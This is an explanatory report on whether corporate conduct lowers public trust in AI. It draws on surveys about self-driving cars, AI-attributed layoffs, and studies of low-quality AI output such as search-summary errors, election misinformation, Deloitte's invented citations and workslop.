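Self-driving cars are the closest precedent in kind, since AI drives them. The American Automobile Association (AAA) has regularly asked US drivers whether they would be afraid to ride in one.

| Survey | Afraid to ride | What had happened recently |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early 2017 | About 75% | |
| Late 2017 | 63% | |
| Spring 2018 | 73% | Uber's fatal crash in March |
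| 2022 | 55% | |
| Early 2023 | 68% | |
| Early 2024 | 66% | Cruise's crash and suspension in October 2023 |
| 2025 | About 60% | |

In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Arizona. The share of drivers afraid of self-driving cars then rose by 10 points, which is probably too much to be chance. Hawkins, in *Self-driving car crashes put a dent in consumer trust, poll says*, linked the rise to several recent crashes. But fear had been just as common a year earlier, at three quarters of drivers, according to Automotive Fleet's *Americans Remain Wary of Self-Driving Cars* (2017). It had only just begun to ease by January 2018, when Korosec, in *A Majority of U.S. Drivers Still Don’t Trust Self-Driving Cars*, reported AAA's estimate that 20 million more drivers would trust a self-driving car than the year before. The crashes seem to have undone that progress, but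 they did not push fear to a new high.

These figures show little about Uber's conduct. Two of the crashes were fatal, and the other involved a Tesla, a different company's car with a different kind of system. Federal investigators later criticised Uber's safety culture, but they had not yet published anything when AAA ran its survey.

The case of Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, was much more like a corporate scandal. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which ran into her, stopped, and then dragged her several metres as it tried to pull over. California's regulators accused Cruise of hiding the dragging from them and suspended its permits. If concealment damages trust in a technology, the damage should be visible in this case.

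AAA's surveys don't show that the Cruise scandal made people more afraid of self-driving cars. The share of respondents who were afraid rose from 55% in 2022 to 68% in 2023, an increase that surprised AAA's director of automotive research, Automotive Fleet reported. But AAA published the 2023 figure in March, seven months before the crash. In the 2024 survey, after the scandal, the share was 66%, according to Telematics Wire's *Most Americans remain skeptical of autonomous vehicles*. Comparing only 2022 with 2024 would show an 11-point rise but hide the fact that it happened before the crash.

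Cruise may still have somewhat damaged trust in self-driving cars. Fear might have fallen further without the scandal, and a national survey could miss a change in opinion in San Francisco, where people encountered the cars. Many drivers elsewhere may never have heard that Cruise withheld anything. A better test would compare people who knew about the concealment with similar people who knew only about the crash.

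Opinion has since improved a little on AAA's question. In 2025, 13% of drivers said they would trust a self-driving car, up from 9% the year before, though six in ten were still afraid, according to Puma, in *Fear in Self-Driving Vehicles Persists*. But the AAA Foundation's *Trends in U.S. Drivers’ Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (April 2026) found that people had become less comfortable over those six years with the idea of riding in robotaxis and fully automated private cars. Both results can be right, because they cover different periods and come from different questions. As of 2026, most American drivers still seem wary, with no sign that several years of development have reassured them.

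The same drivers became more trusting of systems that assist a human driver and more comfortable with fully automated trains and subways. The public evidently judged different kinds of automated transport differently. Malfunction was the most common worry at every level of automation, which suggests that people were thinking more about whether the machine would work than about the character of the company behind it.

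### How closely does AI resemble these cases?

The industry studies suggest that a scandal spreads to others in whatever category people have in mind, such as German cars, infant toys or Swedish funds. "AI" is at least as easy a category to think of as any of these. The toy recalls seem especially relevant because the fault came from a practice that many manufacturers shared. Publishers that rely on language models are in a similar position.

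Rivals may fare differently. BMW could not easily shed its German identity, but a newspaper can promise that people write all its articles. It might then gain subscribers after a scandal at a competitor that used AI, as stricter denominations gained members after the Catholic scandal. The newspaper would gain because readers thought less of AI, so competitors' gains would not show that the technology's reputation was unharmed.

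Nuclear power is a poor guide to the disputes over AI's effect on jobs, poor-quality output and deception, because those build up through many small cases and seldom include anything as sudden or frightening as a meltdown. It would be a better guide if an AI system caused a disaster. The precedents also differ in what companies can do about a shared reputation. Chemical manufacturers, for example, drew up common safety rules after the Bhopal disaster of 1984, but they were easier to identify as a group than the companies whose conduct affects AI's reputation.

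The biggest difference is that people use AI themselves. Hardly anyone has been inside a nuclear plant, and nobody can tell by taste whether an orange is genetically modified. In AAA Idaho's *For many Americans, concept of self-driving is cause for concern*, a spokesman says, "Most people have never seen a fully autonomous vehicle." People therefore had to judge all three technologies mostly by what others reported, but chatbot users can compare a news story about AI with their own experience.

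People who have used a technology seem more likely to trust it. In a 2019 AAA survey reported by Insurance Journal (2019), drivers who used features such as automatic emergency braking were 68% more likely to trust semi-autonomous cars. Some of them presumably bought the features because they already trusted them. Air travel may be a better comparison, since many people have flown and planes occasionally have terrible accidents. A 1988 study by Borenstein and Zimmerman, cited by Freedman and colleagues, found that a crash had little or no effect on demand for air travel.

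Passengers who kept flying did not necessarily feel as safe as before, just as people who keep using AI do not necessarily trust it. Someone with a wedding to attend will probably still board the plane, whereas parents worried about toys could buy books instead.

Familiarity with a chatbot is also less help in judging AI that other people control. Surveys of drivers suggest that people could keep gaining trust in tools that help a person who stays in charge, while becoming less comfortable with systems that decide on their own.

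## Do layoffs attributed to AI turn people against the technology?

The evidence does not establish that layoffs attributed to AI have turned people against the technology. Most Americans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs in the country, and employers blamed it for far more job cuts in 2026 than in any earlier year. But general concern about AI rose fastest in a year when employers hardly ever cited it as a reason for layoffs, and in the best-known cases the only measurable effects were on the company. The clearest sign of an effect on attitudes comes from employees' reviews of their workplaces, which show only a correlation.

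### Other people's jobs and one's own

In June 2026, 71% of US adults told Pew Research Center that AI would lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in August 2024. The share expecting more jobs was 5% both times. The increase therefore seems to have come mostly from people who had been unsure or had expected little difference.

In the same two Pew surveys, the share of people who were more concerned than excited about AI rose by only one point. If expecting job losses were a strong reason to dislike AI, the seven-point rise in that expectation would probably have raised general concern by a few points too. Something else may have offset the effect, but expecting job losses is evidently not the same as being concerned about AI in general.

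People also worry more about jobs in general than about their own. Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg (2024) found that most respondents in the United States and Germany saw digital technology and automation as a major threat to overall employment, while a quarter were concerned about their own prospects. A bookkeeper knows which parts of bookkeeping a machine might get wrong but has only a rough idea of other people's work, so company announcements can shape the general fear more than the personal one.

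Workers' fear for their own jobs is still considerable. In *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears*, Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026) asked American workers how likely they were to lose their jobs to generative AI within two years. The average answer was 20%, pulled up by a frightened minority. Many people gave much lower figures, and 53% of those who do not use AI at work put the chance below 5%.

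For comparison, workers told the Federal Reserve Bank of New York in 2024 that they had, on average, a 13% chance of losing their jobs for any reason in the next year. If both averages roughly reflect what workers believe, they now see AI as the main threat to their jobs. About 160 million Americans have jobs, so a 20% risk would mean about 32 million losing them to AI in two years.

Young adults are even more pessimistic. In a CNBC and Generation Lab survey of 1,088 Americans aged 18 to 34, 45% thought AI would hurt their careers and 10% thought it would help, according to TechRadar's *Young people increasingly don't trust AI*. Large majorities also distrusted the leaders of companies investing in AI, but the survey cannot show whether the threat to jobs caused this distrust.

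### Four companies

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced in February 2024 that a customer-service assistant built with OpenAI had handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month. Klarna said this was two thirds of its customer-service chats and equal to the work of 700 full-time agents. The claim made Klarna a standard example of AI replacing staff, although outside contractors employed most of those agents. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that too much attention to cost had led to "lower quality". Klarna kept the assistant, but he said it would also recruit people so customers could always reach a human.

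Many press reports treated this as a retreat from AI. If the assistant gave worse service, readers could conclude that AI is less competent than Klarna had claimed, but also less of a threat to jobs. The first conclusion could lower trust in AI and the second could raise it, so a single question about trust could miss both changes if they cancelled out. Klarna published figures on customer satisfaction and repeat enquiries, but these measure its own service, not how customers felt about AI elsewhere.

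Duolingo, which makes a language-learning app, drew a louder reaction in April 2025, when its chief executive, Luis von Ahn, published a memo declaring the company "AI-first". He wrote that it would gradually stop using contractors for work that AI could do, and that teams would get new staff only if they could not automate more of their work. Users posted videos of themselves deleting the app, some after years of daily lessons. Von Ahn later said that he had not given enough context and that he did not expect AI to replace the company's employees.

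Duolingo's user numbers give some measure of behaviour. Daily users grew about 40% year on year in the second quarter of 2025, down from 49% in the first. Von Ahn told investors that the backlash had held growth back, though it might have slowed somewhat anyway, as it usually does when an app gets bigger. The slowdown hurt Duolingo whatever its cause, but it doesn't show that people turned against AI. Those who deleted the app may have switched to a rival's AI tutor, or may have disliked AI long before they read the memo.

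Wang and Laufer cite the Levi Strauss case as an example of spillover. In 2023 the company presented its plan to test AI-generated models from the firm Lalaland.ai as a way to show a more diverse range of people. Critics thought the plan would mean less work for human models, particularly those from groups the fashion industry already neglects. Levi Strauss then said it was not scaling back live photo shoots and did not see the images as a substitute for real action on diversity.

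The criticism also reached other fashion brands, but some of them may have drawn it by using AI in a similar way. If so, the public was objecting to the practice, not blaming those brands for Levi Strauss's conduct.

In February 2026, Block, the payments company run by Jack Dorsey, cut about 4,000 of its roughly 10,000 jobs, one of the largest layoffs attributed to AI that year. Dorsey said AI tools let a much smaller team do more. Block had also hired heavily during the pandemic, so AI may not have been the only reason for the cuts. TechRadar's opinion piece *The AI layoff narrative is missing the real story* argues that hype about AI hides older problems at financial technology companies.

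Block's share price jumped after the announcement. Investors do not usually react this way, according to Mark Ma, a University of Pittsburgh researcher writing in Fortune's *90% of executives say AI hasn't boosted productivity* (2026). Ma and colleagues studied AI-related layoffs at US public companies over five years and found an average return close to zero. In any case, share prices reflect only what investors think of a company's prospects.

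The four cases show that announcements about replacing people with AI can anger part of the public, and that the anger can fade before it does a company much damage. None of the cases includes opinion polls that could show whether people also came to think worse of AI.

### How often is AI the real reason?

Counts of AI-attributed layoffs usually come from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps dismissed workers find new jobs. It adds up the job cuts that US employers announce and records the reasons they give. The table combines figures from the firm's *Challenger Report* (2025), the totals from Blumenfeld (2026) in *Challenger Report*, the May count from Prokerala's *AI becomes top cause of US job cuts in 2026* (2026), and the latest AI counts from CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), a Chinese financial news report.

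| Period | Cuts attributed to AI | All announced cuts | AI's share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| January–November 2025 | 54,694 | 1,170,821 | 5% |
| January–November 2026 | 142,393 | 692,510 | 21% |
| May 2026 | 38,579 | 97,006 | 40% |
| October 2026 | about 1,300 | 43,994 | 3% |
| November 2026 | 20,992 | 75,321 | 28% |

AI's share of announced cuts quadrupled partly because employers announced half as many cuts for other reasons. The monthly figures also vary too much to track what AI can do. They rose 16-fold between October and November, but AI's ability to replace workers did not grow that much in a month. A few big employers can greatly change any month's total, and some of their plans stretch years ahead. Procter & Gamble, for example, said in November that it would shrink its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030.

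Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) notes that the count reflects employers' explanations and does not independently measure what caused each cut. It may include cuts that companies blamed on AI but would have made anyway. It also misses any posts that companies quietly leave empty because AI now does the work, since no one is laid off.

Employers' survey answers are quite different from the layoff announcements. Tangermann (2026), in *90 Percent of Execs Say Oops, AI Didn't Help Productivity*, reports that more than 90% of executives in one study said AI had had no impact on employment at their firms. The survey answers and the announcements could both be accurate if a small number of large companies made most of the AI-related cuts. Executives may also be more candid in a survey than in a statement that shareholders will read.

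Hartley and colleagues used employment data to test whether job advertisements fell or layoffs rose as generative AI spread, comparing occupations in which language models could do much of the work with those in which they could do little. They estimated slightly fewer advertisements and slightly more people leaving work in the first group, but the differences could have been due to chance. The estimates were precise enough to rule out anything like mass displacement. Other economists have found losses among young and entry-level workers, which an average across whole occupations could hide.

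The wider labour market looked healthy by some measures at the end of 2026. 24/7 Wall St.'s *P&G and Allstate tie job cuts to AI* (2026) reports that weekly new claims for unemployment benefit had fallen to 181,000, the lowest since 1969. Even so, more Americans claimed benefits in that one week than employers said they would dismiss because of AI in eleven months. Hiring was weak, however. Scripps News' *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) reports that forecasters had expected employers to add 90,000 jobs that month, but they cut 6,000.

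AI is probably the main cause of some of these layoffs and a minor cause, or none, of many others. Nobody can give a reliable percentage. But the data do rule out job loss on the scale workers expect. At the 2026 pace, employers would announce about 310,000 AI-attributed cuts in two years, roughly a hundredth of the 32 million job losses that a 20% risk implies.

### What a false explanation can do

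In late 2026 the airline Qantas announced that it would cut 850 jobs and move some corporate work overseas as part of an AI-driven overhaul with the consulting firm Accenture. *The AI layoff question* (Duneja, 2026) reports that the Australian Services Union accused Qantas of "using AI to launder their cuts to Australian jobs". If the work is going to people in another country, AI has not replaced everyone who used to do it.

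A company might blame AI for layoffs anyway because that sounds better than admitting to falling sales or too much hiring, and because it suggests that the company is modern. A Google DeepMind economist warned in June 2026 that firms might dismiss people just to look technologically advanced, according to the Israeli news report *פרופסור לכלכלה מזהיר* (Walla, 2026).

If the Qantas explanation is false, most people who hear it have no way to find out. An employer ought to know why it is cutting jobs, so it is reasonable for them to believe that AI can now do that kind of work. They will then expect more harm from AI, even though AI didn't cause the job cuts. A false attribution could therefore make people overestimate AI's competence while lowering their expectation that it will do more good than harm.

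Repetition makes this worse. In the statistical model of spillover, bad reports about ten different companies lower trust in an eleventh far more than ten reports about one company, but only because the errors in the reports are independent. When companies all have the same motive to blame AI, their announcements can all be wrong in the same way, so ten may provide little more evidence than one. Readers who don't know about the motive, or who see only a headline that AI was the top reason for layoffs, will count them as ten separate pieces of evidence.

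*Misattributed blame* argues that resentment of globalisation has economic origins, but that people who lose out economically often misidentify the cause, blaming trade for some of the harm done by automation. An employer that blames AI for layoffs caused by offshoring encourages the opposite mistake.

People who learn that Qantas sent the jobs abroad have reason to think worse of Qantas and to worry a little less about AI. But first they have to hear the correction and accept it from a union that also has an interest in the dispute.

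### What employees write about AI

Employees see more of a company's use of AI than the public does, and many review their employers on the website Glassdoor. Among reviews that mentioned AI, the share that were positive about it fell from 81% in 2019 to 43% in 2026, according to Human Resources Director's *Employee attitudes toward AI turn sharply negative*. Much of this fall could come from a change in who writes about AI. Those who mentioned it in 2019 had probably chosen to work on it, while by 2026 they included many whose managers had told them to use it.

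Ma and colleagues analysed millions of Glassdoor reviews alongside AI investments and job-cut announcements, and Ma concludes that AI-driven layoffs lower employees' opinion of AI. Of the evidence on AI-attributed layoffs, this study comes closest to addressing whether they hurt the technology's reputation as well as the employer's.

The finding is weaker than Ma's wording implies. Enterprise DNA (2026), a training company, describes it in a summary as a correlation across more than 3,200 firms. A company in trouble is more likely to cut jobs and to have unhappy staff, who may complain about its AI among other things. Comparing companies that attributed layoffs to AI with companies that made equally large cuts but gave a different reason would help separate the effect of the AI explanation from that of losing colleagues.

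Reviewers may also dislike AI at work for reasons unrelated to layoffs. Since people choose whether to write a review, angry employees may be heavily over-represented. Axios' *When AI messaging outruns the implementation* (2026) gives a similar warning about another analysis, of 4,278 reviews in which employees of large American companies discussed AI. An employee who complains about a clumsy chatbot at work may also still like the one on their phone.

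### What happens when people read about automation

Experiments can test whether news about lost jobs changes opinions, but most have measured opinions about policy. Baobao Zhang, a political scientist then at MIT, ran three for her paper "No Rage Against the Machines". Zhang told people about the threat that automation poses to jobs, then asked about trade, immigration and government help for workers. Axios' *Automation, immigration and fear* (2019) reports that people kept their views on trade and immigration even after seeing evidence that automation was the greater risk. Their support for policies to prepare workers did not increase, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *No rage against machines* (2019).

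These null results are often relevant to claims that automation will cause a political revolt, but less directly relevant to trust in AI, because Zhang did not test whether participants thought worse of the machines. A participant could have become more afraid of automation without becoming more interested in retraining schemes.

A later experiment suggests that this happens, but only slightly. Anil Menon and Zhang gave people forecasts that AI would transform the economy as early as 2026 or as late as 2060. UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) reports that those who read the earlier dates became a little more anxious about losing their jobs, but did not meaningfully change their views on when the losses would come or what the government should do. Perhaps they had heard such forecasts before and no longer took the dates seriously.

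Other researchers found that fear of automation can affect policy views. In an experiment described in Naked Capitalism's *Workers' Responses to the Threat of Automation* (2023), workers who feared automation wanted higher taxes and more redistribution, and planned to join a union rather than learn new skills or change occupation. These results may differ from Zhang's because people find it easier to dismiss a threat to jobs somewhere in the economy than a threat to their own.

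Information can also calm people. Arntz and colleagues gave randomly selected respondents scientific findings on automation's likely effects on the labour market, and these respondents became less concerned. Beliefs about AI and jobs can therefore change. Boffa, Levi and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy and found that knowledge of AI and automation was limited while pessimism about jobs was widespread. People who know little about a subject are less able to judge a company's announcement or an economist's reassurance.

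In the missing experiment, participants would read that a company had dismissed 500 people, and the researchers would vary only the stated reason: AI, cheaper labour abroad or falling sales. Participants would then rate the company, other companies that use AI, and AI itself. A fourth version could give AI as the reason and then reveal that this was false, to test whether opinion of AI recovers. The existing experiments on automation show that people's anxiety about work can shift by small amounts, but they do not show whether a company's decision to replace its staff lowers opinion of AI more than a neutral forecast would.

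### Would people fear for their jobs anyway?

Perhaps companies have little to do with why people turn against AI. AI can write, program and answer the telephone, which threatens people who do those things for a living, and they can see this without an announcement from a company like Klarna. If so, better behaviour by companies might make the transition kinder but would not remove the fear.

Hartley and colleagues found that workers who use AI on the job put their risk of losing their job to AI at 25%, compared with 18% for other workers. Among users, the estimate was about 3 percentage points higher for each extra ten hours a week spent with AI, even when comparing people in the same broad occupation and demographic group. Those who used it for programming or mathematics tended to be more worried than those who used it for writing. Hartley and colleagues suggest that people who watch AI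 do the central part of their job learn that it could replace them.

However, an experiment in Britain did not find that using AI causes such fear. In *Rage Against the Machine?*, Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024) had some of 1,041 working-age adults use generative AI. Those who used it did not feel more at risk afterwards, and they became more positive about the technology. They also became more supportive of progressive social policy, so wanting more protection for workers need not mean disliking AI. One session may not teach people what months of using AI at work would, and the AI of 2024 was much less capable than today's.

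The 18% figure also counts against the view that people learn to fear AI by using it, because people who do not use AI at work are nearly as worried as those who do. The non-users' worry must come from somewhere else, and news of layoffs is one plausible source, along with warnings from AI companies' executives and conversations with friends.

The timing of public concern about AI is the best argument that AI-attributed layoffs are not its main cause. Arntz and colleagues reported widespread fear of automation in the first version of their paper, in July 2022, before ChatGPT was released and before Challenger had recorded any layoffs attributed to AI. Employers blamed AI for only about 4,200 job cuts in 2023, yet Pew's measure of general concern rose by 14 points between December 2022 and August 2023. In 2026 employers blamed AI for more than thirty times as many cuts, and concern barely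 changed.

Companies could still have contributed in 2023 by announcing what they planned to do. British Telecom announced its plans for call centres that year, and Hollywood writers went on strike partly over AI, so the public heard a lot about AI replacing workers before much of it had happened. But ChatGPT had also just let millions of people talk for the first time with a machine that could do some of their work.

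## How does low-quality AI output from companies affect trust?

Poor AI output damages people's opinion of whoever passed it on, but there is much less evidence that it damages their opinion of AI. Readers rate an article as slightly less accurate when they learn that AI wrote it, even if the text is identical, so quality is not the only reason people react badly to AI material. AI answers have improved and more Americans use them, but general concern about AI has barely changed.

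AI output can be poor in different ways, and people may blame different parties for each. If a chatbot gives a voter the wrong deadline, the developer's product has made a factual error. Slop often makes no factual claims, and people object to it because it is ugly, empty or everywhere. A consultant's report with invented sources also contains factual errors, but the client was paying a professional to catch them.

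### Why companies release it

AI has made it very cheap to produce an article, picture or advert. A web page that only a few hundred people read might earn a dollar, which is too little to pay a writer but profitable if the page cost a cent to make. The cost of checking has fallen less, because somebody still has to read the page and look things up. Checking can be most of the cost of a careful AI-written page, which makes it the obvious expense to cut.

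When a publisher saves money by not checking AI output, readers end up doing much of the checking. If an editor would need an hour to check an article, and 10,000 readers instead each spend a minute looking up a doubtful claim, the readers lose about 167 hours in total while the publisher saves an hour's pay. The publisher has a financial reason to check only if it expects mistakes to drive away readers or customers or lead to refunds. Willison (2025) quotes researchers who describe the same problem inside companies, where poor AI work "transfers the effort from creator to receiver".

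Competition also pushes companies to release AI features early, because a search engine that waits until its feature rarely makes mistakes may lose users to a rival that doesn't wait. Developers also have to choose which mistakes to fix first. A co-founder of Forum AI, a start-up that tests chatbots on news, hoped that publishing the chatbots' poor results would push developers to give news the priority they had given maths and coding, according to The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026).

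A company can release imperfect AI output without being careless. A free answer that is right nine times out of ten may be better than no answer, as long as people know when to check it.

### Errors in search summaries and chatbots

Google began showing AI summaries above search results across the United States in May 2024. Users soon found absurd ones, including advice to put glue on pizza. Tulfo reports in *Brands should avoid this popular term. It's turning off customers* that the criticism pressured Google to scale back some of the feature's functions.

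The AI start-up Oumi later tested the summaries for *The New York Times*, using 4,326 searches in October 2025 and again in February 2026, after Google upgraded the model that generates the summaries. The first two rows of the table come from The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*, and the third follows from them.

| | October 2025 | February 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
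| Correct answers | 85% | 91% |
| Share of correct answers that the linked pages did not fully support | 37% | 56% |
| Answers both correct and supported | 54% | 40% |

Google's summaries gave fewer wrong answers in February, but users could confirm fewer of the right ones by following the links.

A Google spokesperson disputed the study in The Deep View's *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem* (2026), objecting that Oumi had used one AI to grade another, on an old test that was full of errors and unlike real searches. The test's questions are also unusually hard because its makers kept only those that at least one AI model had got wrong, so Google's error rate on everyday searches is probably below 9%. Google has also released newer models since the study. Oumi did not check how often people would have found the right answer in ordinary search results.

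An error can lower trust only if somebody notices it. Axios' *Google's AI search fails child-safety tests* (2026) reports that researchers who tested the search tool for child safety found it gave right and wrong answers with similar confidence. In Pew's February 2026 survey, Gottfried and colleagues found that 28% of adults thought chatbots made them better informed, while 5% thought chatbots made them less informed. Among chatbot users, the shares were about 57% and 10%. Some of the users who felt better informed must have believed wrong answers.

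AI mistakes about elections can do more harm than most other mistakes. Before the American midterms of November 2026, the non-profit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a test of seven AI products, using questions that people often type into Google. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reports that 13.9% of October's answers on voting logistics were wrong or outdated, and 5.9% could have led a voter to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step. For voting questions in Spanish, 32% of responses were a refusal, an error or no answer, compared with 14% for the same questions in English.

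In a non-profit's test, Anthropic's chatbot Claude gave wrong or outdated answers to one in three voting questions, compared with one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for OpenAI's ChatGPT. Anthropic told NPR for *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (2026) that some of Claude's safeguards may have been off because part of the test used Anthropic's interface for software developers. The non-profit said it had got comparable results from the ordinary website. Microsoft said it had improved its election answers. Shortly before the results came out, OpenAI had added voting information to ChatGPT from a group that compiles it with election officials, according to OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026).

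Other tests produced very different error rates. *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026) reports a study in which nearly a third of answers were incomplete or outdated, and *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a review of 3,000 AI-written voter guides with error rates as high as 48%. The rates differ partly because testers count different things as errors. The States United Democracy Center found that chatbots had become more accurate but often left things out, such as a link to an official source. Counting these omissions as errors produces a much higher rate than counting only false statements.

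Gardner found that the choice of AI product mattered more than the choice of question. Products also differed widely in March 2025, when researchers at Columbia University asked eight AI search tools to identify news articles from excerpts. Fortune (2025) reports that Perplexity got 37% wrong and Grok 3 got 94% wrong. In the statistical model of spillover, these differences mean that much of a chatbot's quality is specific to it, so a wrong answer from Copilot should lower trust in Copilot much more than trust in ChatGPT. Most people probably also saw fewer voting errors than the 13.9% average suggests, since 44% of American adults use ChatGPT and only 6% use Claude.

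### Slop on platforms and in advertising

Many people on social media do not recognize AI slop. In 2024 Renée DiResta and Josh Goldstein studied 120 Facebook pages that posted AI-made pictures, often to attract followers, and found that many commenters seemed to think the pictures were real. People who mistake an AI-made picture for a photograph do not lose trust in AI because of it. If they later learn the truth, they might think worse of AI, but they might also blame Facebook for showing them the picture or become more suspicious of photographs.

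Viewers are quicker to notice AI in a big company's advertising. McDonald's in the Netherlands released an AI-made Christmas advert in December 2025 and withdrew it within days. It showed a series of festive disasters and suggested hiding in a McDonald's until January. Viewers complained that the people looked unnatural, that AI was taking work from actors and film crews, and that the message was gloomy. Plenty of people called the advert slop, but the production company said its team had worked on it for weeks. If so, it was not slop in the sense of content made quickly and in bulk.

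The loudest critics may not be typical viewers. Coca-Cola's AI-made Christmas advert drew a lot of scorn online in 2024, but it got a top score from System1, which measures how ordinary viewers feel about adverts. Those viewers may have enjoyed the familiar red lorries without noticing, or minding, that AI had made the pictures.

If people notice mainly the bad examples, they will underestimate how good AI is. Suppose that 90 of every 100 AI pictures in a feed are good, and that a viewer recognises 10% of the good ones as AI but 80% of the bad ones. The viewer spots nine good AI pictures and eight bad ones, and concludes that almost half of AI pictures are bad. Now suppose the technology improves, so that only five in every 100 are bad, but the viewer recognises only 5% of the good ones and still recognises 80% of the bad ones. The viewer then spots about five good pictures and four bad ones,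 so their impression hardly changes even though the share of bad pictures has halved.

### Deloitte's refund

In December 2024, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations commissioned the consulting firm Deloitte to review the computer system behind its rules for penalising jobseekers. In August 2025, a journalist told the department that Deloitte had cited two books that do not exist, according to correspondence the department later released. Their supposed author, the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford, had confirmed that she never wrote them. The report also contained an invented quotation from a federal court judgment (Paoli, 2025).

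The department had allowed Deloitte to use certain AI tools to analyse computer code. Deloitte had also used generative AI to summarise a legal case and to complete and format citations, which it acknowledged had probably contributed to the errors. Its staff had apologised at once for what they called poorly transcribed references but, according to the department, did not mention AI. Tania Rishniw, a deputy secretary, asked for the final instalment back. Deloitte refunded more than A$97,000 of the roughly A$440,000 contract, CFO Dive reports.

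Deloitte corrected the citations and the summary of the court case, and maintained that its findings and recommendations still stood. They may well have been sound, since much of the work concerned code rather than case law. But the department had paid for independent assurance, and a reader who finds invented sources has good reason to doubt that the rest of the report was checked.

Rishniw complained about the errors and Deloitte's failure to explain them, not about the use of AI itself. The client, which knew far more about the case than the public did, therefore blamed the firm. Newspaper readers mostly saw headlines about AI errors and may have drawn conclusions about AI in general.

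### What colleagues make of workslop

Workslop is AI-made work that looks finished but lacks substance, so someone else has to repair it. In *Workslop*, a representative survey of 962 American desk workers, 38% said they had received some from colleagues, and dealing with it took them about 3.4 hours a month on average. Almost 53% admitted to sending some, which is more than the share who noticed receiving it, so some of it probably passed for ordinary work.

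People who receive low-quality AI-generated work, or "workslop", often blame the sender. In one survey, about half thought that colleagues who sent it were less creative, capable or reliable, and 42% trusted them less, The Decoder reports. For *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?*, Choudhuri, Meijer and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 people at Microsoft and surveyed another 1,534. They found that workers expect colleagues who share AI-assisted work to take responsibility for it. Someone with that expectation can think less of a colleague for sending a bad AI-written memo without thinking less of AI.

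AI is also responsible for only part of the time employees lose to workslop. They reported spending nearly two hours dealing with each piece, but a researcher told AB magazine that this was only about 20 minutes more than if the sender had not used AI. On that estimate, AI accounts for roughly a sixth of the time. Axios' *AI "workslop" sabotages productivity, study finds* (2025) also points out that employees were writing poor memos and emails well before AI.

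*Workslop* found that people were more likely to send workslop if they had high trust in AI, if their employers encouraged them to use it, or if they had little control over how they used it. Too much trust in AI can therefore reduce trust between colleagues. The University of Melbourne's *AI 'workslop' is creating unnecessary extra work* reports that 66% of employees who use AI at work have relied on its output without evaluating it, based on a survey of 32,352 workers in 47 countries. Business Report's *The rise of 'workslop'* notes that researchers who study workslop blame pressure from organisations more than lazy individuals.

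### The label or the quality?

Some people dislike AI material for its poor quality, and others dislike it because AI made it. Researchers can isolate the second reaction by giving all readers the same text and telling only some of them that AI wrote it.

For *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025) asked 3,861 British adults in mid-2024 to read a news article about universal basic income, a regular payment to every citizen. Half of them saw a version that ended with a statement that ChatGPT had generated it. They rated the article 0.16 points less accurate on a five-point scale than the other half did and were slightly less interested in learning more about the policy, but they were no less likely to support it.

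The label mattered less to participants who had first read a short explanation of generative AI. The results imply a penalty of about 0.08 points for that group and 0.24 for the others. Surprise may therefore explain part of the effect. At the time, only 58% of the British public had heard of ChatGPT, so the penalty could be smaller today.

Wang and colleagues also tested for a kind of spillover by asking participants how concerned they were about misinformation in online news. The label made no difference to their answers. This is mildly reassuring, but the article was ordinary, and a label on an article full of mistakes might have had a wider effect. The question was also about online news rather than AI.

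Earlier experiments on AI labels had mixed results. Wang and colleagues cite two in which the label did not significantly reduce credibility or perceived quality. Altay and Gilardi (2024) found that people doubted headlines with an AI label even when a human had written them, apparently because they assumed that AI had written them entirely. Labelling a headline "false" had about three times the effect, which suggests that people care more about whether something is true than about who or what wrote it.

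Quality can also affect trust when people know all along that they are using AI. *How Researchers Navigate Accountability, Transparency, and Trust When Using AI Tools* (2026) describes how 15 researchers worked with AI tools. Shallow, generic answers left them unsure how far to trust the tools, even when the facts were right, and ten of them used AI only for low-stakes tasks. The sample is very small, and the researchers were judging tools they used themselves rather than something a company had published.

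A better experiment would use a good and a bad version of an article, each with and without an AI label. Participants would rate their trust in AI after reading. The difference between the good and bad labelled versions would show how much poor AI work lowers that trust. The unlabelled versions would show how much of that difference comes just from reading something bad.

### Do good experiences make up for bad ones?

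Google's summaries were wrong 40% less often in February 2026 than in October 2025, yet Pew's measure of concern about AI was slightly higher in June 2026 than a year earlier. This is some evidence that poor output is not a main cause of distrust, but people may still see as many errors as before because they use AI more. If an error rate drops from 15% to 9%, the number of wrong answers stays the same when people ask two thirds more questions. The share of American adults who use ChatGPT rose from 34% to 44% between 2025 and 2026, and existing users may also have been asking it more.

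Rising use of AI suggests that most users find it worthwhile. But doubts about accuracy are a common reason for not using chatbots, so people who had bad experiences may have stopped using them. If so, current users' satisfaction overstates how well AI has served everyone who tried it.

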